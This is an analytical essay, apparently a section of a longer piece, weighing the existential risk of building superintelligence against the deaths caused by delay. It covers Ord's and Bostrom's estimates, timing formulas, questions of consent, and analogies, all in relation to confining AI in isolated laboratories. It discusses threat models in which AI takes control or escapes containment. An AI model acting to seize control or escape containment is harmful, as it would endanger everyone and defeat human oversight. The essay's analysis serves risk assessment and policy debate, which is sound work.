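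Ord's estimates are rough, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, disputes Ord's total of one in six for all dangers including AI, and reassesses AI and pandemics in particular. If Ord put engineered pandemics too high, the case for speed loses one of its two main supports. Background risk may also change over time. For example, weaker AI systems might raise it by making biological weapons easier to produce. If the combined risk were ten times Ord's figure, the highest transition risk worth taking would be about 8%.

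Stephen McAleese made a similar comparison in 2022, using Ord's figures. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment work would lower this by one percentage point a year. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than alignment work would remove. He thought people could wait a thousand years if these were the only other dangers. But he treated engineered pandemics and other future technologies as further transitions to get through, together about as dangerous as AI. An aligned superintelligence might guide people through them, which is a reason to build it first, but governments could also slow those technologies down while waiting for it.

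McAleese's assumption that risk falls in a straight line probably makes waiting look better than it is, since reducing risk from 2% to 1% may be far harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. Small changes in such assumptions can reverse the answer. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model, based on a 2008 survey of risk experts, in which faster AI could easily reduce people's total exposure to the most extreme risks. Using a related model in *Simple DTD model*, Beckstead (2015) found that a modest speed-up could significantly increase the risk from AI itself.

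### How much isolation has to achieve

Binder didn't apply his model to isolation, so the arithmetic from here is an extension of it. Suppose isolation delays superintelligence by d years and lowers the transition risk from q₀ to q₁. Without isolation, humanity's chance is 1 − q₀. With it, people first have to survive the delay, so their chance is e^(−λd) × (1 − q₁). When the risks are small, isolation is the better choice if

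q₀ − q₁ > λd

The reduction in transition risk has to be larger than the background risk that builds up during the delay. Ord's estimates give the following for the assumed ten-year delay.

| Danger that superintelligence would end | Background risk in ten years | Share of a 10% transition risk that isolation must remove | Share of a 1% transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 10 million | One millionth | 1 in 100,000 |
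| Climate change | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 300 | 3% | 34% |
| Everything except AI | 1 in 110 | 9% | 91% |

Someone who puts the transition risk at 10% should therefore accept a ten-year delay if it removes more than about a tenth of that risk. If the risk is 1%, isolation would have to remove nearly all of it to justify the same delay. If the risk is below about 0.9%, a ten-year delay wouldn't be justified even if it made the transition perfectly safe.

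A shorter delay is worthwhile for a much smaller reduction in risk. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 totaled 25 days. Even if they delayed superintelligence by the full 25 days, lowering the transition risk by more than one part in 16,000 would have made them worthwhile.

All of this assumes that isolation lowers the transition risk, which it might not do if it starts a race. Suppose the risk is 10% without isolation, and that ten years in an isolated laboratory would lower it to 6%. Adding the background risk of those ten years brings the total to 6.9%. But suppose isolation also gives a careless rival a chance to build superintelligence first, without the delay, and that the risk would then be 20%. If the chance of this is one in ten, the total rises to about 8.2%, which is still lower than without isolation. If the chance is one in two, the total is 13.4%, which is higher. Isolation reduces the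 total risk only if the rival's chance of being first is below about 24%.

In this example, raising the chance of being overtaken from 10% to 50% makes a difference of over five percentage points, compared with 0.9 for all background risk over a decade. People deciding whether to isolate a laboratory should therefore worry much more about its competitors than about asteroids or the climate.

### Estimates of the transition risk

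Published estimates of the transition risk range from Ng's one in ten million to near certainty. In surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Ord's estimate was 10% for this century, which already assumed that people would work to reduce the risk. Anthropic's head of alignment puts it above 10% for the next decade alone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages (*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban and, according to Bostrom, regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom.

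These people are estimating different things. An estimate for a whole century includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time, whereas Binder's rule depends on the risk of building it in a particular year. Some estimates cover only extinction, while others also include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. This choice can greatly change the estimate. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) compared the arrival of AGI with similar past events and estimated a chance of between 5% and 60% that it would take control of the resources people now control, but a far lower chance of extinction. He calls the exercise rough, and it predates the agents of 2026.

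Estimates of the risk vary enormously, but most of that variation doesn't affect whether a ten-year delay is worthwhile. Anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more should accept isolation if it removes about a fifth of that risk, and anyone who puts it far below 1% should refuse. The most important disagreements are over whether the risk is just above or just below 1%, and whether isolation would remove much of it.

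### The case for speed from ordinary death

Bostrom made a far stronger case for speed in a 2026 paper, which surprised many readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The argument depends on a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. For them, extinction is one of many possible causes of death, and nearly all of them will die of something else.

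He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that went well might cure ageing, so that everybody had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

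which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he gets a rule much like Binder's:

highest risk worth taking = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, which he sets at 2.5%. The chance of dying afterwards is m₁, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the AI risk. If that risk falls by 10% a year, the limit is about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these.

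| AI risk if launched now | Risk falls 0.1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 17 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety work makes moderate or slow progress. A delay is mostly wasted if that work achieves very little, and a long one is unnecessary if it succeeds quickly. Even in this model, somebody who thinks the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year should want a delay of nearly ten years.

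Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects the fastest progress just after somebody builds a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study it directly. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The first 16 months roughly halve the risk, for example from 20% to about 10%. In that example, another year of delay would remove only half a percentage point of risk, while over 2% of the population would die during that year in the model. The best pause is therefore about 16 months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and about six years if it starts at 80% or more.

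He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then be ready to pause before releasing it. This is a reason not to delay research, but it supports using an isolated laboratory for the finished system, since researchers need somewhere safe to study it during the pause. Someone could accept everything in the paper and still want a superintelligence to be air-gapped for its first year or two.

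Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire, and several of them apply to confinement:

- It comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Work moves underground, or to less careful developers and less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security pushes research into the military.
- Computers and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden and harder to control.
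- A temporary measure becomes permanent.

He prefers a pause by a developer that is far enough ahead to give up part of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading developers are only months apart, so a pause of 16 months would probably need an agreement between them.

### Ageing and disease drive the result

In Bostrom's model the yearly chance of dying is 2.5%, which is 2.5 million times Ord's estimate of the yearly existential risk from asteroids and 2,500 times his estimate for climate change. If the choice were between building superintelligence now and never building it, and it did nothing about ageing and disease, ending the threat of asteroids would justify a risk of one in 2.5 million. Ending the existential risk from climate change would justify one in 2,500, and ending every danger on Ord's list except AI would justify about 3.6%.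 The rest of the 97% comes from curing ageing and disease.

Ng and Radoff therefore gave two of the weakest reasons for speed, asteroids and climate change. Bostrom's argument would be almost as strong if neither were a threat, but much weaker if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. He says that if people expected such a treatment soon, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safer. Medical research using special-purpose AI, or results from an isolated laboratory, would therefore reduce the harm from a delay, though Bostrom doubts that it would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

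His figure of 2.5% also overstates the harm of short delays. He gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average, as if they were equally likely to die at any age, but most of them will die when they are old. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. If we use that rate in his formula, with AI risk falling by 10% a year, the highest risk worth taking drops from 19% to about 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so the best answer is somewhat above 6%, but still well below 19%.

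The assumed death rate matters a good deal for the ten-year delay. At a rate of 2.5%, 22% of people would die in those ten years, so somebody who put the AI risk at 10% should refuse the delay even if isolation removed the risk completely. At today's death rate, about 7.6% would die, and the delay would be worthwhile if isolation lowered the risk from 10% to about 2.6%. That large a reduction would be hard to achieve through isolation, but not impossible.

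### Harms that stop short of extinction

Most of the harm from asteroids and climate change would fall short of extinction, so a comparison based only on humanity's survival leaves it out. We can include it by counting expected deaths, which means multiplying the deaths in each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a very large number for a single product.

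Deliberately high guesses are enough to estimate the deaths from asteroids. Suppose that an undiscovered object above 140 metres always kills a million people when it hits, that a 50-metre one does so one time in a hundred, and that an impact causing a worldwide disaster kills a quarter of humanity. With the impact frequencies given earlier, the expected toll is about 2,600 deaths in ten years.

Climate change is much worse. In 2021 the economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of extra CO2 would cause one more death by 2100 if emissions stay high. At that rate, the more realistic cases considered earlier, in which a ten-year delay adds 73 to 183 billion tonnes, would cause 16 to 41 million deaths. Bressler's estimate is very uncertain, and the number of deaths would be about half as large if the world warms less.

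| Cause of death | Expected deaths from a ten-year delay, at most | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many people |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 2,600 | 1 in 3 million |
| Climate change | 16 to 41 million | 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points |
| All causes, including age and disease | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

Climate change matters much more by this measure than by Ord's. To offset the harm from climate change, a ten-year delay has to lower the extinction risk by up to half a percentage point, compared with one part in 10,000 before. Somebody who puts the transition risk at 10% would still find that easy to accept, but somebody who puts it at 0.3% might not. The last row is a limit that no real system would reach, because it assumes that a superintelligence would have prevented every death in the world from the day it arrived. Even on that assumption, a 25-day delay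 would result in about 4 million deaths, as many as cutting the extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points would prevent.

### Replies to Bostrom

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could make people live for 1,400 years. Even if the treatments took 20 years to reach everyone, the 97% limit would fall only to about 95%.

Doubting that such treatments are possible lowers the limit more. If there is a 10% chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, the limit falls to 77%. If the chance is 1%, it falls to 25%. Even that is rather alarming, because a person following this rule would accept a one-in-four risk that everyone dies in return for a one-in-a-hundred chance of very long lives. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might have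 gone extinct long ago.

Bostrom can reply that most people don't value all years equally. Few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He therefore also tried versions of the model in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, or people care less about the distant future. These changes lengthen many of the delays. With a 3% yearly discount on future years, the best delay for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But he also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier.

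In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the paper's perspective because it leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish their importance. Including them changes the answer completely. Bostrom conservatively estimates that the Earth could be home to another 10¹⁶ people. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, lowering the extinction risk by one part in 16 million is worth more than preventing every death in the world for ten years.

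Many philosophers reject this sort of sum because it is unclear whether people who never exist have lost anything. Häggström himself now thinks it is unnecessary, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough for caution. But people who reject the sum can still think that extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths. People alive today want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and they may want these things more than another thousand years for themselves. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

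Bostrom concedes much of this. In reply to similar criticism, he said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He had set aside the effect on humanity's survival for possible later work. Critics object that readers may treat the part as the whole. They have a point, because the conclusion that even very high risks are worth taking depends on what he left out. Still, the deaths of people who are now old or ill are real losses, and anyone who proposes a long delay has to count them. The sensible position seems to lie between Binder's 0.9% and Bostrom's 19%, closer to the lower figure for people who care a great deal about humanity's future.

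### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

Even a risk worth taking may be wrong to impose on people without their consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is opening and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Häggström complains that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

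One earlier case of this kind is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Beforehand, some of the physicists couldn't rule out that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem, found that such a fire was very unlikely, and wrote that more work was highly desirable. The test went ahead anyway. They were right about the physics, but nobody outside the secret project had any say in the decision.

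Proper consent is hard to define here. Doctors need the agreement of each patient, but if each of eight billion people had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected them all. Häggström accepts this and, in his reply to Bostrom, suggests that developers should instead have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Supporters of speed can correctly answer that the sick haven't consented to a delay either, so a ban needs public support too. But developers don't cause the deaths from old age that happen during a delay, and most moral traditions treat killing people as worse than failing to save them.

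Accepting a risk once also doesn't mean agreeing to take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

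Isolating the research doesn't settle who should decide whether to take the risk. A company or government that studies a superintelligence in a sealed laboratory is still taking a risk on behalf of everyone outside, because containment may fail. But the delay before release gives the public time to learn about the system and debate it, provided that the people in charge disclose it.

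## Recognising misleading ways of putting the choice

Few people will calculate how delay and risk trade off before taking a side. Most will hear the choice compared to something familiar, such as a revolver, surgery or a falling rock. These comparisons can explain a view fairly, but they usually take some disputed facts for granted.

### Russian roulette and risky surgery

In February 2026 Stuart Russell accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had used the same image in *Nautilus* magazine in 2023. They thought even "safer AI" would mean playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber".

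In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejects the comparison and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing daily chance of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeded, the patient would gain many healthy years.

The two comparisons differ mainly in what happens to someone who declines. A person who puts the revolver down goes home in good health, whereas a heart patient who refuses surgery soon dies. Hunt and Yampolskiy state their assumption openly: "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence." That isn't quite right, because people are dying now whom a superintelligence might save. But most people are not close to death, as Bostrom's patient is. The table shows how much this matters if a successful operation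 adds ten years of life.

| Patient | Expected time left without the operation | Highest risk worth taking for ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with advanced heart disease | 6 months | 95% |
| An average person alive today | 40 years | 20% |
| Humanity, at Ord's rates for all dangers except AI | About 1,000 years | 1% |

Bostrom's own 97% limit for people alive today comes from the 1,400 years of life they might gain, not from the urgency people associate with a heart patient.

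Surgery is a misleading comparison in two other ways. Surgeons have done many bypass operations, so hospitals know how often patients die, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. An operation also puts only one patient at risk, while a superintelligence could kill everyone. As a reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out, his simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to deliberately killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Many people who might accept the gamble would be horrified by the massacre.

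Comparing the development of advanced AI to roulette reflects who decides better than comparing it to medical treatment, because the people at risk haven't agreed to take part. With either comparison, it helps to ask whose survival is at stake and how long they would survive without advanced AI.

### AI as the asteroid

Ng and Radoff gave asteroids as a reason to hurry, but the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI itself to an asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). If half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, he wrote, people would presumably rush to deflect it. He cited a 2022 survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance, and complained that the main responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. These responses reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists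 have a workable plan to stop an asteroid but can't compete with lobbyists and celebrity gossip.

Tegmark is right that people needn't be certain of a disaster before they act. Some characters in the film oppose deflecting the asteroid because it is valuable, and he thinks people who stress the benefits of superintelligence make a similar mistake. He agrees the benefits could be huge, but only if the system is aligned.

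The comparison is most misleading in suggesting that we know both risks equally well. Astronomers used measurements to calculate a 3.1% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and anyone with the same measurements would have got nearly the same answer. Tegmark's 10% comes from opinions. In the survey he cites, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but a quarter put the chance at zero, and only about one in six of the researchers contacted had replied. If astronomers disagreed that much about a well-observed orbit, we would assume that some had made a mistake. Among AI researchers, the disagreement shows that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk, so it could be well above or below 10%.

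Superintelligence also differs from an asteroid in that it will arrive only if somebody builds it, and the danger depends partly on how they do so. Tegmark's essay lists four things that developers of powerful AI should avoid: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, letting outside programs use it and starting an arms race. He says that the industry had done all four by 2023. Avoiding the second and third would be forms of isolation, while no similar precautions could make an asteroid safer. The essay's list therefore supports isolated laboratories better than its asteroid comparison does.

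One way to test the comparison is to ask what observation would change the estimate, and when anyone could make it. For a newly discovered asteroid, an observation on the next clear night may change the estimate. The break-ins of 2026 were evidence about AI, but experts who saw the same reports disagreed about what the break-ins meant.

### The nuclear power precedent

Supporters of speed also have a favourite precedent, the campaign against nuclear power. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson recalls that activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world by opposing nuclear power. In his view, they burdened it with bureaucracy and drove up its cost, so people burned more fossil fuel, which led to today's climate crisis. Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time and said he thought about this example constantly.

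Aaronson is right that caution can kill people, and that the deaths are easy to overlook. France built dozens of reactors and gets most of its electricity from them, so other countries could have burned much less coal. But he probably blames anti-nuclear activists for too much. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also made reactors less attractive, and cars and steelworks would still have burned fossil fuel. One of his readers added that many activists must have expected oil to run out soon, so they could hardly have foreseen the result. Aaronson himself allows that later events might change the judgement again, for example if global warming turned out to be all that was preventing an ice age.

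A single precedent also proves little, because people can choose one that suits their argument. More caution about leaded petrol or thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would have spared many people harm. Even nuclear technology provides examples on both sides. Aaronson notes that nuclear explosives could have had peaceful uses, including deflecting asteroids, but governments decided in the 1960s not to normalise such uses. He doesn't suggest that this was a mistake.

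Nuclear power is also a poor argument against isolation. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but its containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no comparable building. A country could want many reactors and still insist on a containment building for each one, just as it could want advanced AI research and still insist that it be done in isolated laboratories.

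### Why a good bet can still be too large

The blogger Scott Alexander, who agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power, replied that AI is a different kind of bet. He based his reply on the Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs physicist John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on coin flips and guesses correctly 75% of the time. A win pays as much as the stake. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything looks attractive. In the table, the gambler starts with $1,000 and makes four bets.

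| Share of money staked each time | Average over all possible results | Result after three wins and one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,216 | $1,198 |
| 50% | $2,441 | $1,688 |
| 90% | $4,421 | $686 |
| 100% | $5,063 | $0 |

The average final amount rises with the stake, but the gambler who stakes everything each time has a 68% chance of being broke after four bets. The average is high only because of the 32% chance of winning all four and ending up with $16,000. After fifty bets, the chance of having any money left is less than one in a million.

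The rule finds the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a share f, a win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a chance p of winning, the long-run growth rate is

p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, so a gambler who wins 75% of the time should stake half. As f approaches 1, the last term falls without limit, so staking everything is wrong unless the gambler is certain to win.

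Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should keep making them as long as it can survive the losses. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, they might suffer a few accidents and still end up rich. If they tried ten that each had an even chance of killing everyone, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

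The Kelly rule is a good warning, but we can't use it to decide how much risk to accept. Taken literally, it forbids any action with any chance of destroying everything, and Alexander admits that even the first vaccination had a minute chance of doing so. It also assumes that money the gambler doesn't stake is safe. Humanity faces background risk, so refusing to build superintelligence carries some chance of losing everything too. Alexander doesn't want people to refuse forever, and finds the idea of never trying to create AI rather depressing.

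The rule is more useful as a reason to look for ways to lower the stakes. An isolated laboratory might be one, since a dangerous system that stays inside can harm only the people there. The stakes then depend on how well the containment works, so we should ask how bad the worst failure could be and whether anyone could recover from it.

### Now or never

Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answered that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. The two slogans sound like opposites, but both leave out when or under what conditions superintelligence should be built. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want people to build it eventually, after a very long delay, while Bostrom recommends being ready to pause before release. They disagree deeply about how long to wait and what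 would make it safe to proceed.

Both sides argue this way. Schmidt spoke of betting on AI or constraining it, as if nobody could do both. Calls for a "pause" can be just as vague, because the word covers policies as different as a company using up part of its lead over its rivals, a government imposing a moratorium, and many countries agreeing to a ban. A well-enforced worldwide ban is the most likely of these to become permanent, since nobody would be continuing the work.

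Yes-or-no questions also leave out the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, discusses Bostrom's idea that continued technological progress will almost inevitably produce something that devastates civilisation unless people govern themselves much better. Nielsen contrasts this "vulnerable" world with a "friendly" one, where such devastation is extremely unlikely, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. Even if people will eventually invent everything possible, they can try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. For example, they could get better at detecting disease outbreaks before they make it easier to synthesise DNA. Sagan and Ostro's advice to find dangerous asteroids before building powerful ways to move them follows the same principle. For AI, this would mean developing reliable containment before building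 the systems that need it.

Supporters of speed have a legitimate worry that a delay will become permanent. Bostrom compares the danger to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The people in charge of a launch may always be healthy and fairly young, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, but a single dominant developer or an international body might keep putting off the launch. This is a serious objection to the single-facility proposals, and their supporters could answer it by saying in advance what evidence would end the confinement. OpenAI hasn't done this for its offline policy. It is just as fair to ask supporters of speed what evidence would make them stop.

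### Lists of threats

Ng named pandemics, climate change and asteroids together, and Radoff's list was longer. Listing such threats together makes each sound more convincing. An asteroid could cause human extinction, climate change is already happening, and an engineered pandemic is the most likely of the three to end humanity. Readers may imagine a single threat that is deadly, immediate and likely, although none of the three clearly has all those qualities. On Ord's figures, pandemics account for nearly all the existential risk from the three.

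Listing several problems together can also make it seem that one remedy suits them all. Superintelligence might help to find cleaner ways to make steel, but asteroid defence mostly needs telescopes and money. A system that could design vaccines might also help somebody to design a pathogen.

People who want more caution make lists too. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which have both killed many people, and so made a disputed danger sound more established. Tegmark names more than a dozen other harms from AI, including job losses, mass surveillance and misinformation, but clearly separates them from extinction. Aaronson complained that critics worried about bias and corporate greed and critics worried about extinction both wanted companies to shut down systems like GPT, while agreeing on almost nothing else. He also feared that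 if people called every rude or mistaken answer from a chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening to warnings about AI.

A simple check is to cross out the items one at a time and see whether the conclusion still follows. Removing asteroids from Ng's list leaves his case for speed about as strong as before, while removing pandemics takes away most of the existential risk. The case for confinement likewise has to hold on the risk of extinction by AI alone, without counting job losses, because an isolated laboratory would do little to prevent those once companies could use its results.

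### What the speakers stand to gain

According to Bove, analysts in February 2026 expected American companies to spend more than $600 billion on AI that year. Companies spending on that scale need investors and customers to believe that something extraordinary is coming, so a promise to fix the climate is good for business. Warnings can be good for business too, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling people how powerful it is. A rule that allowed frontier research only in licensed laboratories would also be very valuable to the licence holders.

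Campaigners need attention and donations, which are easier to get when a danger seems close. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Improve the News' *Max Tegmark*, and the institute organised the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month halt. In his essay he quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He points out that most AI researchers, including safety researchers, get money directly or indirectly from large technology companies. But he thinks there are more innocent explanations for their views, such as the difficulty of imagining something that has never happened. Campaigners and academics whose research centres study AI risk should be treated with the same suspicion and charity.

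Governments also benefit from how people describe the choice. Talk of a race helps officials justify secrecy, military spending and export restrictions, and talk of danger helps them justify more control over companies. A government that hosted the only permitted laboratory would gain a great deal of power, even if its concern for safety were sincere.

A person can have an interest in a claim and still be right. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop racing, but that investors would remove any who stopped alone. If so, a chief executive who says that the race can't be stopped may be sincere and also serving the shareholders. If speakers would lose something by saying the opposite, that is a reason to check their evidence more carefully, and people who argue against their own interests deserve extra weight. Bostrom became famous for warning about superintelligence,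 so his paper in favour of accepting high risks is harder to dismiss as self-serving than the same argument from a company. OpenAI lost time by pausing, which counts in its favour, though the pauses may also have helped its reputation.

### Putting the question to the public

In spring 2025 Gallup asked just over 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% preferred the rules and 9% speed. This shows broad support for caution, but Gallup didn't mention that people might die if treatments came later, or say how much danger the rules would remove.

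The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This figure combines people who want to wait with people who never want it built, so it doesn't measure how many would accept a ten-year delay.

A better poll would first ask people how likely they think superintelligence is to kill everyone. It could then ask: "Suppose that keeping this research in isolated laboratories lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, but delayed new medicines and clean technology by ten years. Would you support it?" Asking other groups the same question with a delay of one year, or a smaller reduction in risk, would show which part of the trade-off affects support.
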